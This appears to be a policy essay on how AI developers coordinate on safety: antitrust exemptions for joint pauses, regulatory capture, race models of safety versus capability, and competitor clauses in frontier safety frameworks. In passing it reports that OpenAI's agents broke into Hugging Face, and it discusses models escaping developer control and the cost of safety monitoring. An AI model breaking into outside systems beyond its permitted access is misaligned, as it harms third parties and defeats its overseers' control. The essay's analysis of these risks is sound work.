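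AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue for structured safety talks instead.

The Justice Department has offered to meet with developers but has not offered them an antitrust exemption. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said it wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Stanley Woodward, who later led the antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes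 him as saying that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thinks that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. That is a good precedent for sharing the signs of a distillation campaign or a newly found way around a safeguard. As Mondaq notes, the statement does not settle whether competitors can agree on the pace of development or the date of a release, which a joint pause requires.

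Companies are cautious even about sharing technical information. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security. The federal antitrust agencies made the law less clear in late 2024 when they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they began a public inquiry into new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to include a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but they would not stop customers or states from suing.

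Two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. It would give legal protection to companies that work together to address six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, a serious loss of human control over AI, and theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The protection would cover joint delays in developing or releasing a model if the companies notify the Justice Department first. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

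To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks. That condition would exclude a price-fixing deal that competitors presented as a safety measure. It might also exclude some useful pauses, because ending a race can raise every developer's profits, as it does in Qi's game. A court would have to decide whether a company that expected to profit from a delay could still have agreed to it only for safety.

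## The case that such rules protect the companies that write them

A rule that ends a race among AI developers can also enrich the companies that write it, so outsiders have good reason to ask whose interests it serves. Some critics expect the rules to be too lax because companies won't restrain themselves. Others expect rules that no smaller company can afford to follow. A single rule can have both faults if it requires little beyond what established companies already do, but newcomers would have to pay for all of it.

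### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more.

Suppose a large AI developer has 10 million subscribers, a small one has 1 million, and each earns $20 a year per subscriber. A new rule requires every developer to spend $30 million a year on testing and paperwork. This costs the large developer $3 per subscriber and the small one $30, which is more than it earns, so the small one closes. Its customers move to the large developer, which no longer has a competitor and raises its price by $4.

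| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's subscribers | 10 million | 11 million |
| Its earnings per subscriber | $20 | $24 |
| Its compliance cost | $0 | $30 million |
| Its profit | $200 million | $234 million |
| Small developer's profit | $20 million | $0 |

The large developer gains $34 million from a rule that costs it $30 million. It would gain even without the extra subscribers, because its price rises by more than its average cost does, which meets Salop and Scheffman's general test.

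Customers pay $44 million more and the small developer loses $20 million. After subtracting the large developer's gain, the net loss is $30 million, which equals the cost of compliance. The rule is still worth having if it prevents more than $30 million of harm a year. The rule may therefore be good even though the large developer profits from it, but that profit makes the company's support poor evidence for the rule.

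Companies have faced this accusation before. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. Large mines used more machinery, so higher wages would hurt them less.

The protection could grow if AI models become cheaper to build, because a fixed compliance cost would then be a larger share of the total. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in August 2026 that competitive models appeared to be getting cheaper to build, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A compliance cost of $30 million would add 3% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 30% to that of a $100 million one.

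### Thresholds that miss the companies that set them

Developers can also write rules that exempt their own models. For example, five companies might vote on which models need a long review before release. Their current models score 62, 65, 70, 71 and 80 on a test of hacking ability. The four companies with the lower scores can set the threshold at 75, which delays only the leader's model. If a score of 60 is already enough to help someone break into a hospital's computers, the rule misses four dangerous models. The four companies can then vote to raise the threshold when their next models pass 75.

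After six large technology companies signed the White House accord, former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by such companies "a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had already asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how far it goes.

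The newsletter AI Central points out that the accord says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. It argues that the signatories already do everything the accord asks, so such a law would require almost nothing new of them, while smaller companies and open-weight developers, which let people download their models, would have to build the same structure from scratch.

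That account probably overstates how ready the signatories were. According to CNA, in December they were still agreeing to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, which suggests that some lacked one or the other. The worry about a later law is more convincing, because legislators often start from what an industry already does.

### Committees that need everyone's consent

How a group decides can matter as much as what its members want. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe model two companies that each propose a technical standard. Each company knows how good its own proposal is but not its rival's, and earns more if its own is adopted. Under a consensus rule, neither standard is adopted until one company gives in.

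The one benefit of waiting is that the committee ends up with the better standard, because a company with a good proposal gains more from winning and so holds out longer. But everyone has to do without a standard in the meantime. The next table compares consensus with tossing a coin on the first day, assuming that a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that a standard is worth less the later it arrives.

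| What the winner earns compared with the loser | Value of the standard under consensus | Value with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Twice as much | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Three times as much | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Companies with little at stake quickly reach consensus on the better proposal, but when the winner earns three times as much as the loser, they wait so long that a coin toss would do better. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral member who can break a deadlock may improve on both consensus and a coin toss, even if that member knows nothing about the proposals' quality.

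*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) found evidence of such delays in the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group took longer to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts that arose as the internet became commercial.

In the two-company model, delay hurts both companies equally. If it hurts one less, for example because that company already sells a product that needs no new standard, that company can hold out longer and win with the worse proposal.

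Giving developers a vote on a rival's release would be worse still, because they can gain from delaying it. Suppose developer A has finished a model that would earn it $30 million a month, and developer B needs four more months to finish its own. Until A releases, B keeps customers worth $5 million a month. If A needs B's consent, B can ask for further tests until its own model is ready. The four-month delay would gain B $20 million and cost A $120 million. Each test might look sensible by itself, so it would be hard to prove that B was stalling.

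Company A could win Company B's vote by promising to approve B's next model without much scrutiny. The veto would then make the committee too lenient instead of too slow. A joint body could avoid both problems by having independent experts decide on each model by a deadline and letting the companies vote only on general standards.

### Choosing a verifier that customers will still believe

A developer that picks its own verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explain that the owner of a technology picks the most lenient certifier whose approval still persuades users. A more lenient certifier would not help the owner, because users know which certifiers are easy to please and would disregard its approval.

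Suppose a hospital buys an AI model only if its expected safety score is at least 60. Three developers have different reputations, so the hospital expects their scores to fall in different ranges, with every score in a range equally likely. A verifier reports only whether a model reached its pass mark.

| Range of scores the hospital expects | Average without a check | Lowest pass mark that persuades the hospital | Chance of passing |
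|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | 60 | No check needed | – |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| 0 to 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

With a pass mark of 20, the second developer's approved models score between 20 and 100 and average 60, which is just enough. The developer would avoid a verifier with a pass mark of 50, because its models would fail half the time without winning it any more customers. The third developer needs a stricter verifier because the hospital trusts it less.

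Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao similarly found in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007) that better technologies tended to go to standards bodies that were friendlier to the technologies' owners.

The example helps explain how one system can be easy on established AI companies and hard on newcomers without anyone planning it. A well-known developer can use a lenient verifier, or none, while an unknown one must pass a stricter check to win the same customer. This is partly reasonable, since customers do know less about newcomers.

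The hospital's scepticism also protects only the hospital. If a model could help an attacker hurt strangers, the public might want a pass mark of 70, but none of the three developers would choose it. California's SB 813 lets developers choose among designated verifiers or use none, so the state's own criteria would have to be strict to guard against such dangers. If a licence set a minimum pass mark, developers would gain nothing by looking for a verifier with a lower one.

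### The review framework that only some companies saw

Critics have a concrete example in the White House's secret framework for reviewing models before release, which officials showed to selected companies on 4 August 2026. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally not part of the administration's conversations. Officials had discussed draft rules with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*, which cites Reuters.

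On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The signatories accepted that the government might keep some parts secret for national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure.

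Keeping the rules secret can itself raise rivals' costs, because a company that knows the threshold can design a model and plan its launch around it, while others must guess. It also hides leniency from outsiders. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that rules can restrain AI companies only if people outside those companies know what the rules are.

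The White House answered that some parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to hide the tests, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them, but a weaker reason to hide who must take part or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

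Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Two Democratic senators have separately asked officials how much the industry influenced the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

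People familiar with the White House framework have described terms to reporters that don't clearly favor the companies officials reportedly consulted on it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. That probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might be exempt. Three of the five companies reportedly consulted therefore carry most of the burden. The other two, Nvidia and Meta, may carry none, because Nvidia makes open-weight models and Meta's may not be advanced enough.

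Another weakness of a threshold based on the state of the art is that it rises whenever the leading companies improve their models, so a company that stays slightly behind might never reach it. Its model could be as good at hacking as one that alarmed officials a year earlier and still need no review. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would not have this gap.

### Open-weight developers

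A strict review could hurt open-weight developers more than companies that run models on their own servers. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a cautious reviewer might never approve an open model. Its developer also earns little from people who run the model themselves, which makes a fixed compliance cost harder to cover.

Requests to include open models in such rules are hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Such a rule would burden companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, but a careful official with no commercial interest might also propose it.

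Anthropic did not get its way on open-weight models. The framework exempts them, including Chinese ones, and The Straits Times describes this as a setback for Amodei. If the largest closed developers used the framework to raise rivals' costs, they failed to raise them for open-weight developers. The exemption may not last, since open models that make a leap in ability could later need review, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

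An exemption also changes which models developers open. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer that chooses how open to make its model and another company that adapts the model for customers. Only a closed developer pays a regulatory cost. A developer that opens its model gives up sales revenue but gains reputation and helps the other company improve the model.

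In one example, a closed developer keeps 60% of the revenue and spends 10% of it on running the model. An open developer gets a benefit worth half the revenue and pays to prepare the model for release. Only fully open models are exempt.

| Initial quality of the model | Developer's payoff if closed, without regulation | If closed, with a regulatory cost of 0.10 | If fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
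| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.175 |

The regulation leads the developer of the weaker model to open it, while the developer of the stronger model pays and keeps its model closed. So an exemption for open models puts the cost on the leaders, the opposite of what a company protecting its lead would want. The exemption could also lead the weaker developer to open a model that can still do serious harm. Qiu and colleagues do not include harm to outsiders, so their calculations don't show whether the exemption is wise.

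### The FTC's two concerns

In September 2026, days after Amodei asked for a slowdown and an antitrust exemption, FTC chair Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

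Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar charge. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said he saw no need for an exemption for the three companies to talk about safety.

Ferguson warned about rules that companies had asked for, not rules that had already shut anyone out. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases. He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

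The FTC's inquiry into AI companies concerns a different problem, possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). AI Central adds that the inquiry covers how companies disclosed incidents and contained their agents. The agency is therefore investigating whether developers were too careless, while its chairman warns that they may ask for overly expensive rules.

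These positions are consistent. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the federal AI task force, which is considering how to apply existing liability laws. Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, so a careful newcomer doesn't pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything.

### The businesses that use the models

Seven large companies that use AI formed America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They say AI policy has left them out, according to *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026).

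John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave two examples. Developers must report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses that use the model, even though those businesses have to manage the risk. Suddenly switching off a model because of a safety problem may also create new dangers for companies that have built it into critical systems. Both complaints come from users whom the existing rules left out, and giving them a seat on a rule-writing body would bring in information that developers lack.

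Business customers can also help show when a rule protects the companies that wrote it. They pay more if the rule drives a competing developer out of the market, so their support for an expensive rule is better evidence of its value than a developer's support. But they care most about failures that disrupt their own work, and they may resist a shutdown that would protect other people.

### What would distinguish protection from prudence

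Developers answer the charge that they want rules to protect themselves partly by arguing that size thresholds exempt small companies. The main duties in California and New York, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

This answers the claim that such laws would crush start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a company just over the threshold. If that company has $500 million in revenue and keeps a tenth of it as profit, a $30 million compliance cost takes 60% of its profit. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue and the same profit margin, it takes 0.6%. Requirements that grew with revenue would remove most of this difference.

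The second reply is that the rules apply first to the companies' own models. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework, and the government shut down Anthropic's. Both companies suffered real losses, but the large developer in the first example also pays the full cost of the rule and still ends up better off. We can learn little from a company's losses without knowing what happened to its competitors.

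A large company's response to a proposal to subsidise small companies' compliance would be better evidence of its motives. If the government paid the small developer's $30 million compliance cost in that example, both companies would do the same testing and the small one would stay open. The large developer would lose $30 million from the rule instead of gaining $34 million. A company that supports the rule for safety should accept the subsidy, but one that wants to eliminate a rival has a reason to oppose it.

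Test results could also help in judging a proposal to extend review to exempt open-weight models. The proposal is probably prudent if those models do as well on hacking tests as the closed models under review, but it looks more like an attack on cheap competitors if they do much worse. Researchers can test the open-weight models themselves, because anyone can download them.

Once the state laws have been in force for a few years, economists can check whether companies keep their revenue just below $500 million, which would suggest that the duties above that line are expensive. But there are so few frontier developers that even one or two clear cases might be a coincidence.

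The best evidence about the federal review would be the seven-page framework itself. It would support the government's explanation if it set a fixed level of dangerous ability that applied to every developer, and the critics' view if it made exceptions that matched the business plans of the companies the government consulted.

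## Does learning about rivals slow developers down or speed them up?

Whatever a developer publishes for customers and officials also reaches its rivals. Supporters of disclosure expect this to encourage caution, because a company risks less by being careful when it can see that its rivals are careful too. Critics expect it to show each developer how close the race is, which may make everyone hurry. Formal models support either expectation, depending on how close the developers are, how much luck matters, and what they learn about each other.

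### Skill and risk in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for low capability by skipping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

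If the winner's AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the outcome depends on what the teams know. At this *μ*, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as half the full range of capability.

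If neither team knows any capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, which is worth *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. At full safety, the gain and the loss are equal, so neither team benefits from cutting safety. Both take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero.

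If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2. A team with the maximum capability of 2 still takes every precaution, but a team with a capability of 0.5 takes only a quarter of them. A weak team would rarely win by being careful, so it loses little by skipping precautions. The more capable team always wins, but sometimes both teams are weak, and then even the winner has skipped many precautions. The overall risk is 33%.

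If each team knows both its own capability and its rival's, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could overtake it only with a safety level below zero. If the leader chose 0.4, the rival could win by dropping nearly all its precautions. Two teams with equal capabilities take no precautions. The overall risk is 42%.

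The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With a *μ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

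Frontier developers test their own models constantly, so the top row does not describe them. A disclosure rule would move them from the second row to the third. In this table, that move raises the risk by at most about eight percentage points, and sometimes lowers it. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the risk falls from 56% when capabilities are secret to 42% when they are public.

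### When luck matters too

In the race just described, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. A team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20.

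This matters most for teams that know they are evenly matched. Each then chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With an enmity (*e*) of 1, they take every precaution when *m* is 2, 40% of precautions when *m* is 5, and 10% when *m* is 20. Teams have less reason to cut corners if the other team may win anyway.

In this model, publishing capabilities can increase or reduce competition. Teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one can see that cutting safety won't let it win. With an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are secret or public. With the same numbers, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publication is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous when it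 is below that.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority after the launch showed that a close rival was ahead. An American test failed that December, and the first successful American launch followed in January.

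Secrecy caused the opposite mistake with long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about production. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few it had. But learning the truth did not stop the American build-up, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how the two effects can work, not to test the model.

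In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Competing AI companies all release their systems, so the loser can cause one too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams' precautions count equally, the enmity is 1 and neither team knows either team's capability, each may choose only half as much safety as before. A team that takes precautions gets only part of the benefit, because its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

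A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between countries, and in its model a country that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap increases the risk if the rivals are very hostile.

It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be decisive (a high *m*) when a technology builds on an existing one, because research effort then leads more predictably to progress. Frontier models fit that description fairly well. But customers can use several companies' models, so a narrow lead wins a developer only part of the market. Publishing capabilities therefore seems most dangerous when two developers are equally advanced and both believe the next model will decide who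 dominates.

### Capability, safeguards and release plans

The race models cover only what developers know about capability. Developers can also disclose how they protect a model and when they plan to release it, and rivals may react differently to each kind of information.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had published its models' progress in perplexity over time, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. It hopes they will help establish a shared measure of progress. Rivals can also use them to estimate roughly how fast OpenAI is progressing. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't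 verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

A rival that doubts figures about OpenAI may overestimate or underestimate the company, much as the United States overestimated the Soviet Union's missiles and underestimated its satellite program. An audited measure would prevent that mistake, but it would also give two evenly matched developers better evidence that neither is ahead.

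A leader can also share discoveries instead of scores. In *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. Each can keep the bargain out of self-interest. Similarly, a leading AI company could share useful research with a competitor that agrees to hold back a risky ability.

Information about safeguards is more likely to slow developers down, because it can remove a developer's fear that it alone is being careful. In the earlier example based on the formulas of Choi and colleagues, testing is a company's best choice only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to test too. A vague promise from the rival may not make it that confident, but an outside assessor with access to the rival's tests might.

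OpenAI complained in the November post that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". One such decision concerned monitoring. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skips monitoring could therefore do a fifth more of that work with the same hardware. OpenAI would have less reason to regret using that computing power if it learned that its rivals had similar systems, but it might be tempted to cut its own monitoring if it learned that they had none.

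Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that each of Pachocki's proposed limits is tied to improvements in monitoring. The limits would therefore reveal both capability and safeguards. Developers could see that a rival was close and also that it could not go further without better monitoring.

The effect of disclosing a release plan depends on the planned release date. A developer that wants four more weeks of testing can take them if it learns that its rival's model is at least six weeks away. If it learns that the rival will release next week, it may skip the testing so that it can release first.

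An announced date also has to be believable. In Qi's game, a binding commitment to release late slows the other developer too. An announcement that a company can withdraw reassures rivals much less. A company could even announce an early date to make its rivals release poor models, or a late one to make them relax. When Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, it told reporters that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom. Rivals learned about the schedule but little about whether Anthropic would wait again if it found a danger.

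### What competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's competitor clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The clause sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
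- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information that supports this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this clause. The fourth condition only slightly limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival in lowering safeguards. If the rival's safeguards fell from 80 to 30 on some scale, OpenAI could lower its own to 31. The conditions also leave OpenAI to make the most important judgement, whether overall risk would rise.

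The framework also lets rivals' releases influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have released. If a rival's model already makes an attack easy, OpenAI's model may seem to add little risk. The group can take this into account without the public acknowledgement that the competitor clause requires. Small increases accepted this way could also add up. Ten successive releases that each raised the existing risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

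In May 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Meta's framework of the same month applied its highest threshold to models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A rival's release could therefore loosen Meta's obligations without a separate clause, because an ability that people can already get elsewhere is no longer unique.

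In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause, with an exception. If a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

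This is close to what the leading team does in the race model when capabilities are public, since that team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also means Anthropic's restraint depends on its estimate of its rivals. If it overestimates them, it may continue when its lead was large enough to stop. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe its rivals are close behind, because that belief lets it continue.

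The February change is the closest documented case of a developer using a competitor clause, although Anthropic rewrote its rule instead of invoking an exception. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its own clause, and it announced none in its August and November statements. In August it reported that it had slowed down on its own, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a loss without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its decision doesn't show how a developer would act without such an incident.

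### When each developer only has to match its rival

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each promise only to match the other's safeguards. Each level of safeguards costs a developer $10 million a year. Each level that both maintain earns each of them $15 million, because customers trust AI products more when no major developer is careless. A level that only one developer maintains earns nothing. Both start at level 8.

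| Stage | A's level | B's level | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are strict | 8 | 8 | $40 million | $40 million |
| B lapses | 8 | 3 | −$35 million | $15 million |
| A matches B | 3 | 3 | $15 million | $15 million |
| B tries to return alone | 3 | 8 | $15 million | −$35 million |

When both developers are at level 8, neither gains by changing its safeguards alone. Dropping to level 7 would lower a developer's profit from $40 million to $35 million, and going up to 9 would lower it to $30 million. The same reasoning applies at every other level, so any common level is an equilibrium, including zero. The developers' rule keeps their safeguards at the same level, whether that level is safe or dangerous.

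B's lapse may be an accident, such as losing the staff who ran its monitoring. Once A has matched the lapse, both are $25 million a year worse off, and neither can fix this alone. If B repairs its safeguards before A reacts, both stay at level 8. OpenAI's condition that it must first confirm a rival's failure therefore also helps by giving the rival time to recover.

If B had not disclosed its safeguards in this example, A would not have lowered its own in response, but it also would not notice if B later improved them. To recover, B could raise its level from 3 to 4 and show A that it had, which would cost B $10 million in the first year. If A followed, each would gain $5 million a year, and B would recover its loss after two more years. Both could then repeat the process. A clause that only allows developers to lower their safeguards would not start this recovery, but a promise to raise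 them whenever a rival does would help.

The example assumes that both developers earn more when both are careful. If they earned only $5 million for each shared level, each would save money by dropping its safeguards whatever the other did, so no shared level above zero would be stable. Developers would then keep to a matching rule only if breaking it carried a penalty, as is also the case with joint pauses.

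### Whether stopping alone changes the total risk

Developers defend competitor clauses by arguing that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the danger stays the same and the careful company loses influence. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping the pledge to pause. Whether this is right depends on where the danger comes from.

If an attacker can use either of two developers' models equally well, withdrawing one does not reduce the danger, because the attacker uses the other. Withdrawing one does reduce the danger if each model can cause a disaster by itself, for example by escaping from its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Stopping one of them reduces it to 10%.

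A developer that stops can increase the danger if its customers move to a more careless company. For instance, companies A and B might have 50 million users each, with A's model causing one unit of harm per million users and B's causing three. Together they cause 200 units. If A closed and all its users moved to B, the total would rise to 300. Closing A would reduce the harm only if fewer than a third of its users moved to B.

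This calculation treats B's behaviour as fixed, but B may become more careful once it has one rival fewer to beat. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if one of two teams drops out, the other has no reason to cut safety, and the risk falls to zero. If one of five teams drops out, the risk falls from 67% to 61% when the enmity is 1, *μ* is 2 and capabilities are public. However, every team in that model has the same values, so it can't represent the fear that the most careful developer will leave the race to companies that care less about safety.

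Kaplan's argument is therefore most convincing for an ability that several companies already sell to the public with similar safeguards. It is weaker for a new ability that only one developer has, because stopping would delay the danger until a rival catches up. OpenAI's clause partly reflects this difference because it applies only after a rival has reached the dangerous level. Anthropic's policy depends on the size of its lead, so the company could continue with an ability that nobody else has yet if its rivals were close behind.

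## When have rules written by competitors worked?

A joint rule could keep careful AI developers from lowering their standards to match a careless competitor. AI companies have little experience of enforcing rules on one another, but chemical makers, nuclear plant owners and stockbrokers have tried it for decades. The chemical makers relied mostly on peer pressure, and researchers found no sign that it worked. The other two industries enforced their rules more strongly, though the effect is harder to measure.

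### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt other chemical companies, because the public barely distinguished between them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite figures showing that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

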